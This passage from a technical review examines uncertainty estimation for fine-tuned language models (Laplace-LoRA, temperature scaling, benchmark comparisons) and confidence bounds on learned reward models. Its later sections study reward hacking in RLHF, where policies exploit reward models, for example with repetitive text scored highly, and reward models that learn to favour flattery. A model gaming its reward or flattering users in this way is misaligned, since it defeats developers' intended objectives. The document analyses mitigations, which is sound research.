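They also fine-tuned two larger models to solve mathematics problems step by step. For Qwen2.5-14B, the NLL of the written reasoning was 2.17 with plain fine-tuning, 1.96 with temperature scaling, 0.81 with Laplace-LoRA and 0.51 with their own method. The methods ranked the same for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token, though temperature scaling (1.02) and Laplace-LoRA (0.90) were much closer. Laplace-LoRA's advantage over temperature scaling was clearer here than in their other comparisons. This may be because overconfidence varies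 a lot from one token to the next in long reasoning, while temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every token.

In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) treat a rank-8 adapter as a sum of eight components and learn the probability that each should be switched on. They then average predictions over ten random selections of components. The method adds only 520 trainable parameters to Llama-3.1-8B. They test it on six in-distribution question sets and four distribution-shifted ones, but do not compare it with temperature scaling.

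Laplace-LoRA had a lower ECE than plain fine-tuning in all ten settings, and in three it also beat the new method. Its NLL was worse than plain fine-tuning's in four settings, including ARC-Easy, where it was 1.04 against 0.46. An NLL that high is hard to reconcile with Laplace-LoRA's 90.7% accuracy and ECE of 0.053 on ARC-Easy. If flattened probabilities had caused it, the ECE would be several times larger. If confident mistakes had caused it, the right option would typically need a probability of about one in ten thousand or less whenever the model was wrong. This seems unlikely because Laplace-LoRA usually softens confident answers, so I would not rely much on these NLL figures.

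### What Bayesian Adaptation Gym tested

Samplawski and colleagues at SRI International built their benchmark to compare these methods under the same conditions. They used Qwen3 language models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, and Qwen3-VL models, which also take images, with 2, 4 and 8 billion. Each score is an average over four random seeds.

The nine methods are plain fine-tuning with and without weight decay, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten adapters, Laplace-LoRA and three other Bayesian methods. Two of these three, BLoB and ScalaBL, learn a distribution over adapter weights during training. The third, TFB, adds as much noise to a finished adapter as it can without raising the training loss too much. Four of the benchmark's five authors also created ScalaBL, so they have a stake too. But they say that anyone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier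 should probably collect validation data and fit a temperature rather than use a Bayesian method.

Their criticism of the standard test is that most of its question sets have little headroom, meaning that fine-tuning barely improves the model. What remains is an expensive way to recalibrate answers the model already knew. They added several tasks where they expected fine-tuning to matter more:

| Task | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after |
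|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.912 | 0.918 |
| MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams) | 0.502 | 0.513 |
| SLAKE (yes-or-no questions on medical scans) | 0.789 | 0.892 |
| Winogrande, small | 0.511 | 0.760 |
| SymbolicRegressionQA (matching a formula to a plotted curve) | 0.673 | 0.966 |
| Circuit Logic (the true-or-false output of a circuit) | 0.387 | 0.842 |

The appendix gives the fine-tuned accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model on ARC-Challenge as 0.912, which would mean no gain. The gain on Circuit Logic is smaller than it looks, because the accuracy before fine-tuning, 0.387, is below chance for a true-or-false question. In another experiment on the same task, several methods scored exactly 0.613 with every seed, as they would by always giving the more common answer. Always giving the less common answer would score 0.387. Measured from 0.613, fine-tuning still adds 23 percentage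 points.

Using tasks with more room for improvement did not make the calibration test more informative, because plain fine-tuning was already well calibrated on the two tasks that gained most, each with 10,000 training examples. On SymbolicRegressionQA, the 8-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.016 with plain fine-tuning, 0.014 with temperature scaling and 0.015 with Laplace-LoRA. On Circuit Logic, Laplace-LoRA raised ECE from 0.027 to 0.055.

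### Why Laplace-LoRA became underconfident

On ARC-Challenge, the plain models became better calibrated with size while Laplace-LoRA became much worse:

| Model size (billions) | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, Laplace-LoRA | ECE, plain | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.601 | 0.583 | 0.363 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| 1.7 | 0.780 | 0.771 | 0.200 | 0.064 | 0.183 |
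| 4 | 0.887 | 0.855 | 0.100 | 0.026 | 0.319 |
| 8 | 0.912 | 0.879 | 0.079 | 0.028 | 0.429 |
| 14 | 0.935 | 0.901 | 0.057 | 0.019 | 0.457 |

The 14-billion-parameter model's ECE of 0.457 must come mostly from underconfidence, because a model that is right 90% of the time cannot be overconfident by more than 10 points on average. Its average confidence must have been about 0.44. Its error bars were far too wide, and they also lowered its accuracy by three points, because with four options the averaging can change which one has the highest probability.

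This probably happens because the factor p(1−p) in the curvature formula is close to zero once the model is nearly certain of its training answers. The data then barely narrow the posterior, so the error bars stay almost as wide as under the prior.

The results fit this account. Every run lasted 5,000 steps of four questions each, so training repeated the smaller datasets more often. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Laplace-LoRA's ECE rose with the number of passes through the data, from 0.023 on large Winogrande (two passes) to 0.071 on OpenBookQA (four), 0.351 on ARC-Easy (nine) and 0.429 on ARC-Challenge (18).

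A higher prior precision should reduce the problem. Samplawski and colleagues copied each method's settings from its original code and do not report the resulting precision. On ARC-Challenge, models of 7 or 8 billion weights with Laplace-LoRA had an ECE of 0.075 in Lin and colleagues' comparison, 0.093 in Zhang and colleagues' and 0.429 in Samplawski and colleagues'. The models differ, but a spread this wide suggests that the method depends heavily on its setup.

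### What more training data changes

Winogrande comes in nested training sets of different sizes with a shared test set. The NLL of the 8-billion model shows the methods converging as the training set grows:

| Training questions | Plain | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of adapters | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 3.030 | 0.636 | 2.540 | 0.652 | 0.722 |
| 640 | 2.614 | 0.583 | 1.803 | 0.605 | 0.613 |
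| 2,558 | 1.415 | 0.516 | 0.738 | 0.466 | 0.439 |
| 10,234 | 0.362 | 0.369 | 0.358 | 0.338 | 0.356 |

Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian adapters are most useful when training data are scarce. But their smaller training sets were also repeated more often, since 5,000 steps means 125 passes through the smallest set and only two through the largest. Some of the plain model's very poor NLL on 160 questions must come from so many passes, and stopping earlier might have avoided it.

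The bottom row also shows Laplace-LoRA's best result in the benchmark. On the largest training set, Laplace-LoRA had the lowest NLL of the nine methods at four of the five model sizes, all those with at least 1.7 billion weights. The margins are small, but they appear where the curvature formula would predict, with plenty of data and few passes over it.

### Does a fitted temperature fail when the questions change?

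Temperature scaling is hard to beat on familiar questions, but it fits its one parameter to validation data, and that value may be wrong for other inputs. A Bayesian posterior could widen the error bars specifically for inputs that the training data did not cover.

Lin and colleagues found some evidence that Laplace-LoRA is better calibrated than temperature scaling when the test questions differ from the training data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on OpenBookQA and tested it on six other question sets. Laplace-LoRA had a lower NLL on five of them, by 0.01 to 0.05, and a lower ECE on four. On engineering questions, its ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.161 for temperature scaling. Neither method did well under the larger shifts. Assigning equal probability to four options gives an NLL of 1.39. Laplace-LoRA was slightly better than that on three of the four MMLU subjects, scoring between 1.26 and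 1.35, and worse on law, scoring 1.68.

In the same experiment, limiting the posterior to the last layer's adapter weights gave an ECE of 0.397 on engineering, no better than the plain model's 0.384. The NLL of 1.27 equalled that of full Laplace-LoRA, so a developer looking only at NLL would have missed the difference in calibration between the two.

Samplawski and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen3, with five MMLU subjects and five model sizes. Temperature scaling had the lower NLL in all 25 comparisons and the lower ECE in 19. These are the average NLLs over the five subjects:

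| Model size (billions) | Plain | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.72 | 1.26 | 1.46 |
| 1.7 | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 1.24 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 14 | 1.25 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

ECE can make an underconfident method look robust under distribution shift. At 14 billion weights, Laplace-LoRA's ECE was 0.152 on OpenBookQA and averaged 0.144 on the shifted subjects, while temperature scaling's ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.109. But Laplace-LoRA's confidence was already too low on OpenBookQA, and a fall in accuracy brings low confidence closer to accuracy even if the posterior's uncertainty doesn't respond to the shift.

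Temperature scaling failed in one of the benchmark's tests. Circuit Logic problems can appear as a drawn circuit or as an equivalent logical expression. After training on expressions, the 4-billion-parameter model had an NLL of 0.773 on circuits. Temperature scaling raised this to 0.848, while Laplace-LoRA lowered it to 0.703. The fitted temperature was probably slightly below 1, which reduced NLL on expressions from 0.288 to 0.286 but made the model even more overconfident on circuits. On a two-way question, Laplace-LoRA can only move probabilities toward 50%, so it cannot increase overconfidence.

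Even so, 0.703 is worse than a coin flip, which scores 0.693. Across both directions and all four model sizes, Laplace-LoRA beat temperature scaling in two of eight cases, tied in one and lost in five.

On the largest Winogrande training set, temperature scaling gave a worse NLL than plain fine-tuning at every model size. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because there were about 30,000 validation questions. The validation questions came from a part of the dataset that the smaller training sets leave out, and they may be easier for the models than the test questions. If so, this unintended difference was enough to make the fitted temperature a poor match for the test questions.

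A fitted temperature can be wrong for new inputs, but the evidence that Laplace-LoRA does better is thin. Its prior precision must also be fitted, on training or validation data, and can be wrong for new inputs in the same way. A fairer test would first adjust both methods to have the same average confidence on familiar questions, then compare them on questions from a different distribution.

Samplawski and colleagues also tested the 8-billion-parameter vision-language model on shifted images by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the medical scans in SLAKE. Accuracy fell for every method. At the highest noise level, the plain models remained confident in their wrong answers, while Laplace-LoRA and the other Bayesian methods were much less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive. This measure covers only wrong answers, so a method that was equally unsure about its right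 answers would score just as well.

### Active learning and memory

Active learning repeats query selection over several rounds. Samplawski and colleagues simulated this with SymbolicRegressionQA and the 8-billion-parameter vision-language model. They trained an adapter on ten random questions, scored 1,000 unlabelled questions, and added the ten highest-scoring ones to the training set. They then trained a fresh adapter on the enlarged set and repeated the process.

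For the plain and temperature-scaled models, the score was the entropy of the predicted answer. The Bayesian methods used BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement):

$$\text{BALD}(x) = \text{entropy of the average prediction} - \text{average entropy of the individual predictions}$$

This is the disagreement term from the earlier split of total variance, with entropy in place of variance.

All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA achieved a lower NLL than the non-Bayesian ones, and ScalaBL did especially well. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that Laplace-LoRA estimated the curvature poorly because it had so few training examples. The vanishing factor p(1−p) would have the same effect, since the first adapter trained for 1,000 steps on ten questions.

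The test changes two things, though, because each method chose its own training questions and also produced the probabilities used to compute its NLL. A method could therefore get a lower NLL by being better calibrated on small datasets, even if its questions were no more informative. Training the same plain model on each method's questions would separate the two effects.

Laplace-LoRA also used far more memory at prediction time than any other method, and its memory use grew steeply with model size. The sampling methods run one sampled adapter at a time, so their peak memory is about the same as a single adapter's. Laplace-LoRA has to compute Jacobians, which requires storing intermediate results from every layer for the backward passes. Lin and colleagues found almost no extra memory use (a factor of 1.004), but they measured it during training, when plain fine-tuning also runs backward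 passes. They also found that a prediction with Laplace-LoRA took 4.4 times as long as one with a plain adapter.

### How much uncertainty an adapter can reveal

All these methods start from one pretrained model, and what that model failed to learn may not show up in its adapters. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measure how much of a model's epistemic uncertainty appears as disagreement between models. They begin with the average loss of an ensemble's members and subtract E, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly random. The rest splits into two parts:

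$$\underbrace{\bar L - E}_{\text{epistemic}} = \underbrace{\bar L - L_{\text{ensemble}}}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{ensemble}} - E}_{\text{invisible}}$$

The visible part is the improvement from combining the members' predictions, which is zero if they all agree. The invisible part includes errors the members share, for example because none is large enough to represent the right answer. For a well-calibrated model, the left-hand side equals the information about the next token that the model fails to extract from the text.

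They estimated both parts for several families of public models and for small character-level models they trained themselves. Both parts shrink as a power of model size, but the visible part shrinks more slowly. For the Qwen models the exponents are 0.118 for the visible part and 0.276 for the invisible part, so a model ten times larger has about 24% less visible uncertainty and 47% less invisible uncertainty. Larger models therefore have less epistemic uncertainty in total, and a larger share of it is visible as disagreement. That share depends on E, which nobody can measure directly.

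This is encouraging for ensembles whose members trained separately from the start. Adapters share almost their whole history. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues let the members share a fraction b/T of their training before they separated, the fraction of the disagreement lost was about

$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

Models that shared half of their training disagreed 63% less than independently trained models, and those that shared 90% disagreed about 82% less. Pairs of LoRA adapters disagreed a quarter to half as much as fully trained copies that separated at the same point. LoRA pairs that shared 62.5% of their training therefore had roughly 8% to 15% of the disagreement between independent models.

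These branching experiments used small character-level models, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did not test a Laplace approximation. They argue that it has the same limitation because it describes the region around a single trained network. This argument also helps explain why an ensemble of ten adapters did so poorly on small Winogrande sets, with an NLL of 1.80 compared with 0.58 for temperature scaling. An adapter ensemble is a much weaker baseline than a true deep ensemble, and beating it is little evidence of how much epistemic uncertainty a method captures.

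### From test questions to the models in use

The largest model in any of these Laplace-LoRA tests has 30 billion weights, and the largest in Bayesian Adaptation Gym has 14 billion. By late 2026, open-weight models with hundreds of billions of weights are common, and developers use language models to write long answers and carry out multi-step tasks. The trend in memory use makes Laplace-LoRA harder to apply at that scale, and its calibration on ARC-Challenge was worst for the largest model.

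The difference in tasks may matter more than the difference in size. A multiple-choice question has two to four possible answers, and the model's probabilities for them add up to one, whereas a long answer isn't chosen from a fixed list and its probability depends on wording as well as on whether it is right. Zhang and colleagues tried one solution on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. They sampled several answers from the posterior and used the share that agreed as the confidence. Their method had an AUROC of 0.821 and BLoB had 0.819, but they did not include Laplace-LoRA in the comparison.

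The main comparisons omit AUROC. Samplawski and colleagues report accuracy, ECE, NLL and the Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities), none of which isolates how well a method ranks its answers by confidence. Temperature scaling cannot change that ranking on two-way questions, so ranking is where an input-dependent variance could help most, but the standard test does not measure it separately. The test also excludes reward models, which return a score with no list of options to check it against.

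## Putting confidence bounds on learned rewards

Human comparisons of two responses to the same prompt give information about the difference between their rewards but not about the rewards' absolute level. This limits what an error bar on a reward can mean.

### From comparisons to rewards

The Bradley–Terry model, published by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, turns rewards into probabilities of preference. If r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ is

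$$p(y \succ y') = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\bigr)$$

where σ is the logistic function. A difference in reward, or margin, of 0.2 gives a probability of 55%, like the split between the two jokes, and a margin of 2 gives 88%. Training looks for weights that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the preference probabilities. The members of an ensemble can therefore learn different constants and appear to disagree when they don't. Eisenstein and colleagues address this by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pulls the sum towards zero.

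The penalty fixes the constant only by convention. Two terrible responses would get rewards centred on zero, and so would two excellent ones. If the model learned only from comparisons within prompts, a claim that a response has a reward of at least 1 therefore means little. A developer who wants to rule out bad actions needs a lower bound on how much a response's reward exceeds that of a particular reference response, because that difference is meaningful.

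### The Bayesian linear head

The Bayesian linear head is the last-layer method applied to comparisons. Let z be the final features of a prompt and response, and θ the weights of the last layer, so that the reward is θᵀz. A comparison depends on the difference between two feature vectors, z⁺ for the preferred response and z⁻ for the rejected one. The Laplace approximation then gives θ a Gaussian posterior with covariance H⁻¹, where

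$$H = \sum_{\text{comparisons}} p(1-p)\,(z^+-z^-)(z^+-z^-)^\top + \delta I$$

Here p is the model's probability for the rater's choice and δ is the prior precision. The uncertainty of a reward and its confidence bounds are

$$u(z)=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}, \qquad \theta^\top z \pm \beta\,u(z)$$

The multiplier β sets how conservative the bounds are. If the Gaussian posterior is right and the response is chosen in advance, the interval with β = 2 contains the response's reward about 95% of the time.

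*RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich study comparing methods, like earlier work, leaves the factor p(1−p) out of H. This makes H easy to update when a developer uses it to select comparisons for labelling. But p(1−p) is at most 1/4, so leaving it out makes the data's contribution to H at least four times too large. In directions that the data constrain well, the error bars are then at most half as wide as they should be.

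The prior has a scale problem in the opposite direction. *RewardUQ*'s formulas average the training loss over comparisons but sum over them in H. With 62,000 comparisons, the same regularization setting therefore acts as a prior 62,000 times more precise in training than in H. In directions the comparisons don't constrain, the error bars are about 250 times wider than the training prior implies. So u(z) is not strictly a posterior standard deviation, and no single β can correct both errors.

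### What a guaranteed bound requires

The theory behind such bounds comes from linear bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and observes a noisy reward. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011) assumes that the expected reward is exactly linear in known features of the action. It then constructs an ellipsoid around the estimated weights that contains the true weights with high probability. *Residual Bootstrap Exploration for Stochastic Linear Bandit* (2022) writes out the radius of an ellipsoid of this kind, which in the notation used here is

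$$\beta = R\sqrt{d\,\log\frac{1+NL^2/\delta}{\alpha}}+\sqrt{\delta}\,S$$

d is the number of features, N the number of observations and α the permitted probability of failure. R limits the noise, L is the largest length a feature vector can have, and S is the largest length the true weight vector can have. If the true weights lie in the ellipsoid, the bound holds for every possible response at once.

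For a yes-or-no label, R is 1/2. With a feature vector of 4,096 entries and length at most 1, 62,000 observations, a prior precision of 1 and a failure probability of 5%, the first term is about 120, and S is added to it. Using comparisons instead multiplies the first term by at least four, because the slope of the logistic function is never more than 1/4.

These guarantees are pessimistic, but their multipliers are large mostly because there are so many features. Even if the Gaussian posterior were exactly right, an ellipsoid that contained the true weights with 95% probability would have a radius of about 65. A multiplier of 2 is enough for a response chosen in advance, while 65 covers the worst response that a search could find. Training against a reward model is such a search, but real text cannot produce every combination of features, so the multiplier needed for training is probably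 between 2 and 65.

Reward models don't meet the other conditions either. Nobody knows whether human preferences are linear in a language model's final features, and nobody can state S in advance. Fine-tuning the whole reward model also changes the features, which the theory assumes are fixed.

In practice, researchers set β by hand. *RewardUQ* uses 0.5 for the linear head and 2 for both an ensemble and a dropout method. These settings may be sensible for comparing methods, but they come with no guarantee.

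### Two intervals can hide a precise comparison

*RewardUQ* calculates bounds on each reward separately. To find the highest probability that one response is preferred to another, it combines the upper bound on the first response's reward with the lower bound on the second's. This can greatly overstate the uncertainty of the comparison.

Suppose two responses have features (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3), and that the training data consist of 100 comparisons with the same features. The difference is always (0, 0.6). With a prior precision of 1 and the p(1−p) factor left out,

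$$H = 100\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0.36\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&37\end{pmatrix}$$

Each reward has an uncertainty of √(1 + 0.09/37), or about 1.0, so the two intervals have a combined half-width of 2.0β. The standard deviation of the margin is 0.6/√37 = 0.099, about 20 times smaller than 2.0. Almost all the uncertainty about each reward comes from the first feature, which the two responses share, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other.

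If the estimated margin is 0.5 and β is 0.5, the separate intervals give a probability of preference between 38% and 82%, while the margin's own error bar gives 61% to 63%. *RewardUQ* would classify the prediction as unconfident because the separate intervals overlap, even though the comparisons determine the margin fairly precisely.

However, the missing factor makes the margin's error bar too narrow. Restoring the factor raises the standard deviation to 0.195, and the posterior probability that the model has ranked the two responses wrongly rises from about one in five million to one in 190.

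### What RewardUQ measured

The ETH Zurich researchers compared four methods:

| Method | Where the error bar comes from | Largest base model |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | The formula for u(z), with fixed features | 32 billion weights |
| MLP ensemble | Disagreement between 20 small networks on top of fixed features | 32 billion |
| LoRA ensemble | Disagreement between eight adapters | 4 billion |
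| Dropout with DPO | Disagreement between 20 random dropout masks | 4 billion |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses, without a separate reward model. The change in the probability the model gives to a response serves as that response's reward.

The base models were Qwen3 language models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights, and Skywork models with up to 8 billion weights that had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 comparisons, and repeated the training on two other datasets. They tested on RewardBench, whose comparisons cover chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

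Expected calibration error (ECE) was mostly below 0.10. For the bounds, the researchers measured a similar error, the average amount by which the upper bound on a probability falls below the observed frequency. This error was mostly below 0.04 but rose sharply for the MLP ensemble on the 32-billion-weight model.

Very wide bounds can easily give a low bound error. For example, the error is zero if the upper bound is always 100%. An error of 0.04 also doesn't show that the error bars contributed anything. Each comparison enters the test in both orders, so every overestimate has a matching underestimate, and bounds of zero width have a bound error of half the ECE. A model with an ECE of 0.08 and no error bars would therefore score 0.04. The Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion weights have bound errors below 0.01, which look better but could also reflect wide intervals.

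To compare methods, the researchers used a ranking score that rewards correct predictions whose intervals don't overlap and penalizes wrong ones. With w as the share of predictions that are correct, it is

$$\frac{\text{confident and right}}{w+0.2(1-w)}-\frac{\text{confident and wrong}}{(1-w)+0.2w}$$

where the numerators are shares of all predictions. Very wide intervals score zero because none of the predictions count as confident. But the score can also favour having no error bars. Suppose a model is right on 800 of 1,000 comparisons, and its intervals separate the responses in 400 of the right cases and 40 of the wrong ones. Its confident predictions are wrong 9% of the time, compared with 20% overall, so the intervals are informative. The score is 0.37. Shrinking every interval to a point makes every prediction confident and raises the score to 0.40.

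By this score, the linear head was best in most settings, but the MLP ensemble beat it on UltraFeedback. Both methods did well with the Skywork models, which were already tuned for rewards, but with the general-purpose Qwen3 models they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which can adapt the features to the task. This fits the theory, since a linear head needs features in which preferences are close to linear.

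The researchers left out reinforcement learning so that they could study the error bars in isolation. Their results therefore concern a fixed set of responses, not responses that another model has learned to produce because the reward model overrates them. A stronger test would use responses learned in this way and report both how wide the bound is and how often the true reward falls outside it.

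### Penalizing uncertain rewards

Reward over-optimization, also called reward hacking, occurs when training keeps raising the reward model's score while the quality of the responses falls. In one example from *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024), a model answered a question about charitable companies by repeating phrases such as "ensure quality and quality" over and over. The reward model scored this response 7.1, while a larger model used as the standard of quality scored it −0.9.

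One remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the reward, either kσ or kσ², where σ is the standard deviation. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the second form. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a penalty τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the original one. They imagine an adversary who can make the distribution of possible rewards worse, but pays τ times the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old. The worst case is

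$$\tilde r=-\tau\log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-r/\tau}\bigr]$$

For a Gaussian reward with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ − σ²/(2τ). The penalty approaches zero as τ grows. For an ensemble, the value approaches the lowest reward any member gives as τ approaches zero.

In the earlier example, response A has a reward of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and response B has 2.2 and 0.2. At τ = 1 their penalized rewards are 2.88 and 2.18, but at τ = 0.1 they are 1.75 and 2.00, so B ranks higher. Multiplying the variances by ten has the same effect on the penalty as dividing τ by ten. A developer who tunes k freely can compensate for a variance that is wrong by the same factor everywhere, but Hahami and colleagues note that the variance has to be calibrated when k is fixed at 1/(2τ). They also simplify by using the same τ for the adversary and for training, so the theory doesn't determine how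 cautious to be.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that pessimism helps under favourable assumptions. It analyses best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks one. If the features are Gaussian and the true reward is linear in them, choosing by a suitably penalized reward is strictly better than choosing by the estimated reward alone.

### Tests of the penalty

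Yang and colleagues tested the penalty with Laplace-LoRA. In place of human judges, they used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion weights to label comparisons for training a reward model with 70 million. The gold model makes over-optimization measurable because it can score any number of responses. A language model with 1.4 billion weights wrote 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the small reward model chose among them.

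Without a penalty, the gold score rose at first and then fell as n increased. Both kinds of penalty reduced this decline. An ensemble of ordinary reward models did much better than a single one, and adding Laplace penalties to the ensemble improved it further. The formula for this combination assumes the members' errors are independent, so the variance of their average is inversely proportional to the number of members. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that the members share, so the combined error bar can be too narrow. Because the experiment tried a range of values for k, it is stronger evidence for penalizing uncertainty than for the estimated size of the variance.

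In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) apply a last-layer method to reward models with 7 billion weights. They bound the reward's error by b√(zᵀM⁻¹z) plus a constant, assuming an infinitely wide network with a positive definite neural tangent kernel (NTK). They drop the constant because it doesn't affect which rewards are more uncertain, though a lower bound on a reward would need it.

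M sums zzᵀ over individual responses instead of using the differences between them, as H does. In the example with 100 comparisons, M is diag(201, 19), which makes the first feature look better known than the second, although no comparison contained any information about the first. If a new response with features (2, 0.3) is compared with one with features (1, 0.3), the standard deviation of the margin is 1 under H but only 0.07 under M. M measures how familiar the features are, and a feature can be very familiar even if no rater has compared responses that differ in it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a related penalty from the covariance of features in the original model's responses, and this penalty has the same limitation.

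The familiarity score was still useful. In a test with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, it rose as the gap between the reward model's score and the gold model's widened. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less well, especially on TL;DR, where the task is to summarize Reddit posts.

Zhang and colleagues then trained language models with AdvPO, which maximizes the average reward minus that of reference responses, assuming the worst-case weights within an ellipsoid. Subtracting the reference reward removes uncertainty that both responses share. On TL;DR, judges (people and GPT-4) preferred AdvPO to ordinary reinforcement learning in 75% of cases and the reverse in 18%. When ordinary reinforcement learning used the same references, they preferred AdvPO in 55% of cases and the reverse in 39%, so much of the gain came from the references. Subtracting the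 uncertainty from each reward separately, without references, beat ordinary reinforcement learning 50% to 30%.

A newer comparison is less favourable. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compares AdvPO with a variance penalty from an ensemble of three reward models and with the paper's own method, SignCert-PO. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a gold model preferred the trained model's response to one written by a person. Some entries are averages over three runs and others come from a single run.

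| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | No uncertainty penalty | Ensemble penalty | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
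| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

AdvPO beat training without an uncertainty penalty in five of the six settings, once by only 0.1 points. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, it mostly prevented damage, leaving results about the same as before reinforcement learning. The ensemble penalty helped only on AlpacaFarm and did badly elsewhere, though its reward models were smaller. Ono and colleagues used the gold model to tune every method, which a developer without a gold model couldn't do. The tuning would also have hidden errors in the overall scale of the variance.

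SignCert-PO starts from how this kind of reinforcement learning works. For each prompt, the language model writes several responses, and training makes those above the group's average reward more likely and those below it less likely. The method asks how far the last layer's weights would have to move to put a response on the other side of the average. If A is the response's reward minus the average, and h − h̄ is the same difference in features, the distance is

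$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\lVert h-\bar h\rVert}$$

Training then multiplies A by 1 − ε/Δ, which reduces the influence of responses with a small Δ and reverses it when Δ is below ε.

This distance treats every direction in weight space alike and needs no training data. Ono and colleagues show that a Laplace approximation gives a similar measure, with √((h − h̄)ᵀH⁻¹(h − h̄)) as the denominator. The ratio is then the number of posterior standard deviations between the response and the average. Uncertainty that all the responses share cancels out, as it does in the margin's error bar. SignCert-PO's good results may come more from using differences than from its simple distance measure, but the comparison with AdvPO changes both at once.

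Both approaches still need the KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues lowered its coefficient from 0.01 to 0.001, the gold reward collapsed both with and without SignCert-PO.

Another option is to set the width of the error bars from observed mistakes. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) does this with conformal prediction, which chooses intervals wide enough to cover a stated share of held-out examples. On three preference datasets, it reports better calibration and less reward hacking than ordinary training. However, conformal guarantees normally require new inputs to resemble the held-out examples, and reinforcement learning moves the responses away from them.

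### When the labels are the problem

All these error bars take the labels as given. They estimate how much the learned reward might change if the developer collected more labels of the same kind, so they can be narrow even when the labels reward the wrong thing.

Suppose that raters choose a flattering answer over an honest one 70% of the time, and that one feature separates the two. The reward model learns a margin of about 0.85 in favour of flattery. With a prior precision of 1, the standard deviation of this margin is 0.21 after 100 comparisons and 0.02 after 10,000. A lower bound set two standard deviations below the estimate (β = 2) therefore rises from 0.42 to 0.80. If the developer wanted honest answers, the extra data has only reduced the model's uncertainty about the wrong objective.

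The same numbers could arise from disagreement among raters, with 70% firmly preferring the first answer and 30% considering it harmful. The Bradley–Terry model assumes a single reward function and treats the minority's choices as chance. The error bar is just as narrow, so the developer couldn't detect the minority's objection from it.

Defenders can reply that limited data is still one cause of reward hacking. Ono and colleagues found that SignCert-PO helped most when the reward model had the fewest comparisons, 116,000 in their experiment. An uncertainty penalty may therefore be useful even though it doesn't correct a wrong objective.

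Another option is to use a wider set of models. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. The models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data but disagreed about the responses that optimization produced. Models from different pretraining runs disagreed more. They note that analytic error bars for a single pretrained model leave out the uncertainty due to differences between pretraining runs.

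Even the ensembles with different pretraining shared some errors. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answers. Disagreement between members cannot reveal these errors, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that optimization can still exploit them because they move the ensemble's average. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members' errors average out to zero, the policy approaches the best achievable one as the ensemble grows, with a gap that shrinks as one over the square root of the ensemble's size, but that if the members share a bias, the policy approaches the best one for the biased reward.

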